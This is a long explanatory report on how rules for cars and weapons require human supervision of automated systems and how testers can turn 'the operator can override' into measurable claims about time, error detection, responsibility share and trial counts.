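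A 2026 extension lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and lets the system start manoeuvres. Hands-off driving removes one of the two physical signs of engagement, so the check depends much more on where the driver is looking. Drivers who decide to change lanes have normally looked for a gap first. When the system starts the lane change, they have to notice it, judge it and stop it if it is unsafe, which is closer to the task of a Patriot operator who can veto the system's actions in automatic mode.

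The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, opposes the extension. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, its automation specialist Frank Mütze objects that the rules blur the distinction between assistance and automation while "the human remains 100% legally responsible". The group argues that drivers grow less attentive as systems become more capable, and that people are poor at passive supervision.

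The original regulation's drafters accept much of this argument. They write that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it, supervise it less and even mistake it for full automation. The disagreement is over whether monitoring and warnings can counteract this effect. An eye-tracking camera could well do better than a steering-wheel sensor, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. But the camera would still miss a driver who is watching the road while thinking about something else, and hands-off driving gives that driver less to do.

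### The fallback user on the motorway

Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, took effect in January 2021 and was the first UN regulation for Level 3. It covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited speeds to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, amendments have allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes.

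While the system is active, the person may do other things if national law permits. The person must stay in the driving seat with the belt fastened and respond when the system issues a request to take over, called a "transition demand". The manufacturer must show that the system can detect whether the person is available, keeps driving during the handover, and stops the car if nobody responds.

A Level 3 system must detect when it reaches its limits and request that the driver take over, whereas Regulation 171 allows a Level 2 system to rely on its driver to catch what it misses.

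### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

Regulation 157 covers one feature on one kind of road. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted two much wider texts, UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 Agreement. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Bennett Jones, describes them as the first global rules for Levels 3 to 5. Both texts exclude systems that rely on modifying themselves in real time as they learn.

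Neither text binds manufacturers automatically. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told the parties to the 1958 Agreement that Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The regulation therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation 26 has no direct legal effect until a country puts it into national law.

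Both texts distinguish two kinds of automated driving feature. An ADSF-1 feature can call on a fallback user to take over. An ADSF-2 feature needs no fallback user, but its vehicle may still carry human users, as SAE pointed out in a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. After leaving its operational design domain, either kind of feature must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place, in line with traffic rules. The regulations call the stable, stopped state at the end of such a fallback a "mitigated risk condition".

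### The competent and careful human driver

The general safety requirement is that the system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This standard applies to the machine and does not specify how competent or careful the fallback user has to be.

In comments to the US regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained that the standard does not define the baseline or specify how to demonstrate equivalence. The carmakers want objective measures for particular scenarios instead. They have an interest in rules that let them self-certify, but the criticism is sound because a driver's competence could mean a low crash rate, quick braking or a habit of keeping a safe distance, and a system might do well on one of these and badly on another.

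Draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to determine and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the guidance treats this driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would explain how they determined and applied the standard, taking account of national differences. They could compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both, and no approach would be considered better than the others. Manufacturers that use crash data from a population of drivers would have to select and process it appropriately.

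Regulation 157 shows that a narrower version of the standard can produce a pass or fail. One model in its guidance describes how a competent and careful driver reacts when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. Testers can simulate the same cut-in for the model driver and the automated system, and check whether the system hits a car that the model driver avoids. The result depends heavily on those numbers and covers only one kind of event.

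A manufacturer's choice of comparison can therefore determine whether its system passes. An assessor should ask for the choice in writing before the results are known, or the manufacturer could pick whichever comparison makes its system look best.

The new texts also contain two requirements that look stricter. The draft Global Technical Regulation said the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" and "shall comply with traffic rules". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called the collision rule unachievable because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles need time and distance to stop. SAE proposed making the rule more workable through guidance that would require a root cause analysis after any collision in the manufacturer's real-world tests or the assessor's confirmatory tests. If the system had contributed to the collision, the manufacturer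 would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause.

### Duties concerning the user

For features with a fallback user, the system must confirm that the user is ready before it gives up control, according to the summary of the rule in *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT. If the user is absent or does not respond, the vehicle brings itself to a mitigated risk condition. The system must also keep showing the information the user needs to take over. Guidance proposals give ambient lighting, tell-tale lamps and dashboard colour changes as examples.

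The standard for readiness is less settled. The regulation's test is whether the user is "suitably engaged", and one criterion is that the user's gaze is on "the driving task relevant area". A guidance proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs divides this area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Under the proposal, looking at just one of these zones could be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. A glance at a single mirror would be weak evidence that someone who has been watching a film understands the traffic ahead.

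According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC asked for changes in September and October 2026 that would require the user to be physically in position to operate the controls and to have shown an appropriate response to the transfer of control. The changes would also allow the user's gaze to move between several relevant areas instead of staying on one. The response requirement is the most useful to a tester because it concerns what the person does, and a person can sit correctly and look in the right direction before they can drive safely.

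The same group found that the regulation does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. If one laboratory starts timing at an advance notice to get ready and another at the formal request, they will report different takeover times for the same person in the same handover. The group proposes that an advance notice should not count as the start.

Their other proposals concern the handover itself:

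- The system would keep safe control until the handover was complete, reducing its own input gradually as the user took over.
- It could increase its input again if the vehicle became unsafe.
- If the user was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the system would end the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition. After a handover that the user had requested, it could resume driving instead.
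- Films, games and similar activities that the vehicle provides only during automated driving would stop when the handover began.

The adopted text does not include any of this yet. A manufacturer could still do all of it voluntarily, and a tester can check whether it does.

The motoring federation FIA notes in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the regulations require clear guidance for users on the system's operation and limits. It warns that even if a vehicle can drive itself, an ordinary driver may not know how to use the system safely. The FIA also argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, but national law decides this.

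### A safety case in place of a fixed test

Japan's representative presented the drafts to the UN forum in March 2026 and explained that they rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The meeting report is on the *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) page of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

A manufacturer starts with a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities it uses to control risk from design to the end of the vehicle's life. Auditors examine this system. The manufacturer then tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and assembles a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. Under Regulation 185 a type approval authority reviews the case, while under the Global Technical Regulation a designated assessor may do so, according to Inside Global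 Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The assessor also runs confirmatory tests. Draft guidance would allow these tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. After sale, the manufacturer monitors and reports on the vehicle's performance, and an onboard recorder keeps safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026).

A fixed set of tests could never cover everything an automated vehicle meets on the road, and manufacturers could tune their systems to pass it. A safety case can cover far more situations, but the outcome depends on who reviews it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that regulating a company's processes sets no minimum level of safety performance, and that third-party review does not remove the subjectivity.

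The rules leave much open about how a manufacturer should support a claim that fallback users will take over safely. Draft guidance encourages manufacturers to test people who resemble the expected users in behaviour and skill, not only engineers, and to explain with calculations how they chose the number of participants. But a proposal on the rule for "sufficient" tests of the fallback response removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample. The guidance sets no minimum number of users, so an assessor has to judge whether a trial on, say, twenty employees supports a claim about the general public.

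Some duties may also not be assessed. In September 2026, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. It asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. Until the drafters settle this, a certificate of approval does not prove that anyone checked a particular duty towards the user, so an auditor should trace that duty to the evidence in the safety case.

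The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Even after adoption, the guidance will explain the regulations without adding obligations.

### Remote supervisors and vehicles without a driver

The drafters left remote assistance for later. A British paper of October 2026 distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a distant person performs the driving task. It also lists remote termination, in which someone disables the automated feature until further notice, and remote fleet management, in which someone observes vehicles without driving them. The paper suggests considering rules for how a vehicle must behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive. For now, national and state rules, including those of Germany and California, set most of the duties.

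A vehicle that needs no fallback user may still need other people to intervene. Draft guidance on police officers and others who direct traffic allows a feature with a fallback user to hand control to that user when it receives an instruction from one of them. For vehicles without a fallback user, the manufacturer may arrange for someone to intervene remotely, or let the officer drive. Anyone assessing a claim that a vehicle has "no human role" should look for such arrangements and ask who tested them.

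Passengers can also create a problem by asking to drive, if the vehicle has controls. Canada and its partners worry that Regulation 185 could be read as requiring the system to start a handover whenever a user asks. They propose that a feature without a fallback user should start a handover only if it can assess that the person is available to drive.

### The United States

US federal law has no counterpart to Regulation 171 or Regulation 185. US safety standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to determine by itself whether a vehicle complies, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the "competent and careful" standard does not meet this requirement. The carmakers nonetheless supported adoption of the Global Technical Regulation, and the US delegation praised the work. The United States has not yet decided how much of the regulation to put into its own rules.

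NHTSA has reviewed 81 safety standards to see how they apply to unconventional designs such as automated vehicles. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, human-machine interfaces and remote assistance. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, so a final version is some way off. Meanwhile, companies must report certain crashes involving Level 2 and automated systems.

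The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in the US House, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for automated vehicles. That would bring federal law closer to the UN approach, although requiring a safety case is weaker than requiring an authority's approval.

The states decide most questions about the person's role, and *Automated Driving Roles* shows how much their rules differ. Florida treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under its traffic code. Texas does the same but generally sends the citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company that holds a commercial authorisation. California regulates the person who operates the vehicle or causes it to operate, and issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The same driverless car could therefore have a different legal operator in each state.

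A model law from the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts statutes for states to adopt, would have a company declare to the state that it is the "automated driving provider" for certain vehicles. The state could register an automated vehicle only if the vehicle had a declared provider. This would be useful to testers because they would know in advance who has to produce the evidence. The model law applies only in states that have enacted it.

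### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to writing the line between Levels 2 and 3 into law. Under the Act, a vehicle drives itself only if nobody is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a feature authorised as "self-driving" if its safety depends on a person watching the road.

The person in the driving seat may be a "user-in-charge". BSI's *User in charge*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as someone in the vehicle who is qualified to drive and in a position to operate the controls while the automated feature is engaged. Another entry, *Fallback user* (2023), adds that a fallback user on UK roads will be a user-in-charge.

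The Act protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the feature is engaged, with some exceptions. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for the driving and can be fined or lose its authorisation. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the vehicle, and loses the protection if they fail to respond to a transition demand in the time allowed. The length and clarity of that demand therefore affect criminal liability as well as safety.

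Britain's safety standard resembles the UN's. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and a level safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The report also discusses the need for a measurable standard.

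The full authorisation regime has not started, so no British driver can yet rely on the Act's protection for a user-in-charge. A tester can still use the Act to see who will be responsible.

### China's mandatory standards

China has been quicker to set dates for its requirements. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721, a mandatory standard for cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a Level 3 fallback user fails to take over, the system must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk, and it must be able to change lanes to do so. This ability matters because stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in a live lane, and a track test can check for it.

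The Chinese delegation told the UN forum that its national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation with "additional and more detailed provisions". China's definition of a fallback user is also more demanding in one respect, because the person must be able to recognise a request to intervene or an evident vehicle failure that affects the driving task, such as a burst tyre. A test that only issues requests would not check whether the person can recognise such a failure.

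The industry ministry published a separate draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025. For pilot schemes at higher levels, a vehicle manufacturer has to apply together with a "use subject", the organisation that puts the vehicles into service.

### Why the EU AI Act adds little

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop it.

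However, Article 2 exempts road vehicles from most of the Act. It lists older product laws, including those on vehicle approval, and applies only a few of the Act's provisions, not including Article 14, to high-risk AI covered by those laws. The Act instead amends the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, into account when it writes future technical rules on AI safety components. A carmaker therefore does not have to prove compliance with Article 14 itself.

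*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's technical rules for fully automated vehicles. A 2026 amendment aligned several of its definitions with the UN framework. To find out what a European fallback user must do, a reader should therefore start with the UN regulations and national traffic law.

The AI Act excludes military systems more completely. It does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. Article 14 therefore does not cover an air defence battery in an EU country, even if its operator faces the same automation bias that the article describes. If someone later uses a military system for a civilian purpose, the Act can apply to that use.

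## Turning a supervision requirement into something that can pass or fail

Many supervision rules, including UN Regulation 171, Directive 3000.09 and Article 14 of the EU AI Act, contain some version of the clause "the operator can override the system". A manufacturer could cite a stop button as evidence of compliance with any of them. To find out whether the button would help, a tester has to break the clause into smaller claims and give each one a measure, a threshold and a test condition.

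*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that policies calling for "meaningful" oversight set no standard for what counts as meaningful. Officials were often free to override the algorithm, but most of the evidence suggested that this freedom did not improve outcomes.

### Five claims in one clause

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to reduce a risk reliably. The person must have an action available that changes what happens (causal power) and know enough to choose it (epistemic access). They must also have self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention, and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The paper calls a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to give the operator causal power.

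*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the knowledge condition further. The right cues must be available, and the person must notice them and interpret them correctly. The paper also distinguishes whether a person is capable of intervening from whether intervention is feasible at that moment.

For an override, these conditions reduce to claims about authority, information, time, skill and effect. The table applies them to an imaginary air defence battery in automatic mode, using invented thresholds.

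| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Test condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: the operator may stop an engagement alone | Share of stops made without asking permission | 100% | Normal chain of command, with a superior who is hard to reach |
| Information: the display shows what the operator needs to spot an error | Share of planted errors whose telltale cue appears in time | 99% | Crowded airspace and a degraded data link |
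| Time: the operator's response fits the time budget | Share of responses that take effect before the last useful moment | 95% | No warning of the event, late in a long shift |
| Skill: the operator stops wrong engagements and allows right ones | Shares of wrong and right engagements stopped | At least 90% of wrong ones, at most 5% of right ones | Ordinary crews with an ordinary workload |
| Effect: the stop command stops the weapon | Share of commands that halt the engagement | 99.9% | Every operating mode, with jamming and software faults |

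The table doesn't cover whether the operator is willing to stop an engagement. An operator who could stop one but fears a reprimand for doing so still meets a requirement that the operator "can" stop it. A tester should therefore ask what happened to the last person who stopped an engagement wrongly.

A battery could do well on each of the five claims and still give poor protection. If each claim held in 95% of engagements and the failures were independent, all five would hold in only about 77% of engagements. Testers therefore also need end-to-end trials in which a real operator has to stop a real error.

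When such a trial fails, the separate claims help locate the cause. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Pentagon, argues that experiments must include actual operators or close surrogates and must make both human and machine decisions visible. Without records of what the display showed, where the operator looked and when the command left the console, testers cannot tell which of several possible causes made a stop late.

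EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), a European industry code of practice, gives carmakers a similar checklist for Level 3 systems. It has developers check whether the driver can take back control at any time, whether the actions for doing so are intuitive, and whether drivers perceive the system's outputs quickly enough to react appropriately. Two engineers could watch the same trial and disagree about what counts as "quickly enough" unless someone sets a limit in seconds.

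### Choosing the thresholds

US rocket launch rules set a numerical threshold for an override system. Launch operators use a flight termination system to destroy a rocket that strays off course. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the system to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at the 95% confidence level. The supporting analysis must account for storage, transport, handling, maintenance and the operating environment.

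The required reliability can also depend on the harm a failure would cause. Guidance in the Federal Register (2025) describes two grades of flight safety system for operators who rely on aborting a flight. These operators need the highly reliable grade if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties in uncontrolled areas, and may use a reduced grade if the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01.

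Weapon and vehicle testers could use this method by estimating the harm from a failed override and then setting the permitted failure rate. But the launch figure of 0.999, which corresponds to the "effect" row of the table, describes equipment, which engineers can analyse part by part. Nobody can calculate an operator's skill that way, so evidence for the claims about operators has to come mainly from trials with people.

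### The time budget

An override takes time at each of six steps:

time needed = detection + alert + understanding + decision + transmission + machine response

The claim about time holds if this sum does not exceed the time budget. The last moment when a supervisor can usefully intervene usually comes well before the collision or the missile's arrival.

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry that first becomes detectable 361 metres away. The car would cover that distance in about ten seconds, but the driver has less time than that to respond because the car also needs room to stop. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 93 metres, so the brakes must start to work within 7.4 seconds.

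Suppose that radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying straight at the battery at 680 metres per second. It will arrive in about 29 seconds. The defenders need to destroy it at least 5 kilometres away, a distance it will reach about 22.1 seconds after detection. Their interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and needs five seconds to travel that far, so it must launch within about 17.1 seconds of detection. Suppose the battery holds its fire until then, to give the operator as long as possible to veto the launch.

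The table adds up the steps, using invented but plausible average times.

| Step | Car (seconds) | Missile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by the sensors | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Alert to the person | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Understanding | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Decision | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Transmission of the command | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Machine response | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **Time needed** | **5.4** | **16.5** |
| **Time budget** | **7.4** | **17.1** |

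Both overrides succeed on average, but small changes can make them fail. On a slippery road that halves the car's braking, the driver must override within 4.8 seconds, and the same driver is too late. If two missiles appear together and the operator considers them one at a time, the second decision takes another nine seconds and misses the deadline by a wide margin. The test condition therefore has to specify the road surface or the number of targets.

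The battery's firing policy matters even more. If the battery fires as soon as it alerts the operator, six seconds after detection, the interceptor reaches its target at about 15.5 seconds. The operator's stop command takes effect a second later, too late to prevent the hit, even though the console has a working stop button and the operator has permission to press it.

The steps also change with the type of system. A Level 2 system can fail without any alert, so timing must start when the error first becomes visible. Starting at an alarm would leave out the time the driver takes to notice the error.

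### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

Average times are useful for a first check of the budget, but slow responses cause the accidents, so a display with a faster average can still be the worse one. In the car example, the machine's steps take 1.4 seconds, which leaves the driver 6.0 seconds to understand and decide. Suppose drivers take 3.5 seconds on average with display A and 4.0 seconds with display B, but their times vary much more with display A. Suppose also that response times follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long slow tail, with medians of 3.0 seconds for A and 3.95 for B and log standard deviations of 0.55 and 0.15. Then about 10% of drivers exceed the 6.0-second limit with display A and only 0.3% with display B.

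The mean response time can also leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no response time to average. Testers should count non-responses as failures and report the share of people who miss the limit.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the "controllability" rating in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, estimates how likely a driver is to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. The classes run from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). The definitions assume an attentive driver, but drivers' attention is often in doubt after the car has been steering itself for an hour. Takeover experiments measure how long drivers need to take back control.

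Adding up the slowest 5% of times for each step usually doesn't give the slowest 5% of total times. The sum is too high if delays are unrelated, because few people are slow at every step, but it is about right if one cause, such as fatigue, slows every step together. Timing the whole response, from the first sign to when the response takes effect, avoids the problem.

### Catching planted errors

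An operator can respond in time and still add nothing, for instance by approving whatever the machine proposes. Testers can check for this by planting errors among the machine's correct outputs and recording which outputs the operator rejects. The hit rate is the share of errors rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs rejected.

Neither rate means much alone. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that, unless false alarms are limited or penalised, a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything. An air defence operator who rejected every proposed engagement would stop all the mistaken ones but leave the base undefended.

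Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An operator who rejects 90% of errors but also 60% of correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.0. One who rejects 80% of errors and 5% of correct outputs has a d′ of about 2.5, despite catching fewer errors. A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell errors from correct outputs. If either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as is common in small trials, the formula has no finite value, so analysts usually apply a small correction.

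A suspicious operator may also reject a bad output by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested AI models as overseers, therefore recorded a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer named the actual fault. Testers can do the same with people by asking them to name the fault after each rejection.

Although it comes from education, *EduPanel* (2026) illustrates what such a test can find. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%, which implies a d′ of about 1.1. Noticing an error often didn't change what they did next. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI output was wrong and 17% where it was right. An override works only if the operator acts, so testers should score the action the operator takes.

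It is difficult to plant errors that are hard to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in psychology papers. AI models caught the first batch too easily, and making the errors harder to catch required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Similarly, a weapon tester might remove the radio reply that would identify a friendly aircraft, which is a subtler test than giving an airliner an absurd speed.

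Test results also depend on how often the automation fails. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), the automation failed silently in every automated drive, after the researchers had warned drivers that it might. Frequent failures make data collection efficient, but people who encounter one every two minutes are likely to be more alert than people who encounter one a year. Hit rates from such a trial are probably closer to operators' best performance than to their everyday performance. Studies of automation bias examine how far people follow a machine that is usually right.

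When errors are rare, even an operator with good scores can also stop more correct engagements than wrong ones. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 engagements and 10 are wrong. An operator with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate stops 8 of the wrong ones and about 50 of the right ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At the least, testers should compare the machine alone, the person alone and the two together. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only for the most demanding standard, which is that the pair can eventually outperform either alone.

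### Measuring the person's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much of the final outcome comes from the person. For a weapon that labels objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the last word to an operator, their measure is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's label and Z is the final action, to engage or not. H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the label, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The operator's share is 0 if the label perfectly predicts the action and 1 if the label does not help predict it at all.

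Suppose the machine examines 100 objects and labels 20 as targets, two of them wrongly. Three operators all leave the other 80 alone, but each treats the 20 differently.

| Operator | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 2 | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Rejects only the wrong labels | 2 of 2 | 0 of 18 | 14% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 1 of 2 | 9 of 18 | 43% |

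For the operator who rejects only the wrong labels, the 18-to-2 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits. It applies to a fifth of the objects, so H(Z|Y) is 0.094 bits. This operator engages 18 of the 100 objects, so H(Z) is 0.680 bits and the ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is about 0.14.

The coin-tosser gets three times the score of the perfect operator because Resp(Z) measures influence, and random interference is a kind of influence. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a careful operator should approve everything when the machine makes no mistakes. The measure is therefore most useful when testers plant errors. If an operator's score stays near zero while the machine is making errors, the operator is not supervising it in practice. A high score counts in the operator's favour only if their d′ is also good.

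Douer and Meyer use the model mainly to predict how much influence a rational operator would have. When the person and the machine's designers want the same outcomes, that influence depends largely on the person's sensitivity (d′) relative to the machine's. Once the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, the person's share of the influence falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. A rational operator with poorer information than the machine should usually defer to it, so keeping such a person in the loop adds little control.

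The model also gives the same share for a human in the loop and a human on the loop, because both make the final decision with the same information. This result depends on the model ignoring time, which determines whether the veto works at all in the missile example. The weapon calculations also assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows exactly how good the machine is and has information unrelated to the machine's. The model assumes a stable system, so a crew that is still learning would need repeated measurements.

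In experiments reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people's measured share of responsibility was mostly close to the model's prediction. The exception was less accurate people working with an accurate system. This is worrying because many future weapon operators may be in that situation.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that require more than an operator's ability to intervene. As Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe them, the tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to a proper moral and technical understanding of the system held by at least one person who designs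 or uses it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and not with the humidity. This suggests a test in which a commander adds a building to a list of protected sites and the tester checks that the weapon no longer attacks it. The tester then changes something that should make no difference, such as the order of the list, and checks that the weapon's behaviour stays the same. Each trial can pass or fail, but only after someone has chosen which reasons the weapon should respond to. No experiment can settle whose reasons count, or which should take priority when a commander's orders conflict with the safety of people nearby.

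Testers can assess tracing by asking people to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar situations and to explain who would be responsible for the result. A wrong prediction is evidence of poor technical understanding, but moral understanding is much harder to grade. The condition also requires only one suitable person, so an engineer at the manufacturer could satisfy it even if the operator at the console doesn't understand the weapon.

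Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the theory more practical by proposing four properties. One is a "moral operational design domain", which covers where a system ought to operate as well as the conditions it can handle. George and colleagues then tried to measure parts of three of the properties in a study of 24 drivers. After each simulated drive, the drivers rated statements about their experience, such as having sufficient control, and the researchers compared these ratings with reaction times, steering forces and other behaviour.

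The data supported one of the 15 expected links between behaviour and ratings. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car was following a pre-recorded path, so it could not understand the driver at all. More problematically, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. The researchers suggest this may be because late reactions require bigger corrections, which make drivers feel more in charge.

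The drivers were all students and researchers at one university, aged 23 to 36, and the study describes its results as preliminary. Even so, the results are a good reason not to accept an operator's feeling of control as evidence of control. Testers can measure particular signs of tracking and tracing, but nobody yet has a score that would show that either condition is met.

### How many trials are enough

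Suppose 30 operators each face one planted error and all 30 stop it in time. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately:

p = 3 / n

Thirty trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as roughly 10%. Showing that people meet the 0.999 reliability that the launch rules require of equipment would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Guidance used with ISO 26262 requires far fewer. It accepts 20 valid trials, all successful, as enough for class C2, which shows only that about 85% of drivers can control the situation.

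A single failure in 30 trials raises the upper bound to about 15%. The team may then improve the display and test again, but it must restart the count because the earlier successes came from a different design. Dropping the failed trial as a fluke would make the bound meaningless.

The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, and repeated trials with the same people are not independent. One operator may have sharp eyes or a habit of checking the identification reply, and will bring that advantage to every trial. Statisticians allow for this with a correction:

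effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. Suppose 10 operators complete 300 trials each, with no failures. With a modest correlation of 0.1, these 3,000 trials are equivalent to only about 97 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 3%. If results depended entirely on the person, the 3,000 trials would be equivalent to 10. Testers can't estimate the correlation when there are no failures, because every result is the same, so they have to estimate it from other data or assume a cautious value.

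Some studies already account for clustering. *EduPanel* widened its confidence interval to reflect it, and George and colleagues included a separate effect for each driver in their models. When money is limited, a tester checking an override will usually learn more from a hundred operators doing three trials each than from ten operators doing thirty each.

This kind of testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the military already fields explosive systems with limits this low, based on analysis because testing could not establish them. They recommend a similar argument, in effect a safety case, for autonomous systems. Such an argument can support a very low failure rate for the stop circuit, but if the only evidence about operators is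 30 successful trials, it cannot justify assuming that operators fail less than about one time in ten.

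## Testing whether a driver is paying attention

A driver heading for a stationary lorry at 130 km/h has about 7.4 seconds before the brakes must take effect. A driver who spends the first four seconds reading a message has 3.4 left, about one second less than it takes to understand the danger, decide and brake.

A Level 2 system may give no alarm in that situation, so its safety depends on the driver already watching the road. Carmakers try to ensure this with driver monitoring, which uses sensors to assess the driver's state and warns a driver who seems inattentive.

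### What the sensors measure and miss

| Signal | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | A small twisting force on the wheel | A hand that rests too lightly, or an object that supplies the force |
| Touch | Contact with the rim | Where the driver is looking |
| Head position | Which way the face points | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | Whether the driver takes in what is there |
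| Eyelid closure | Long blinks and closed eyes | A driver who is awake but distracted |

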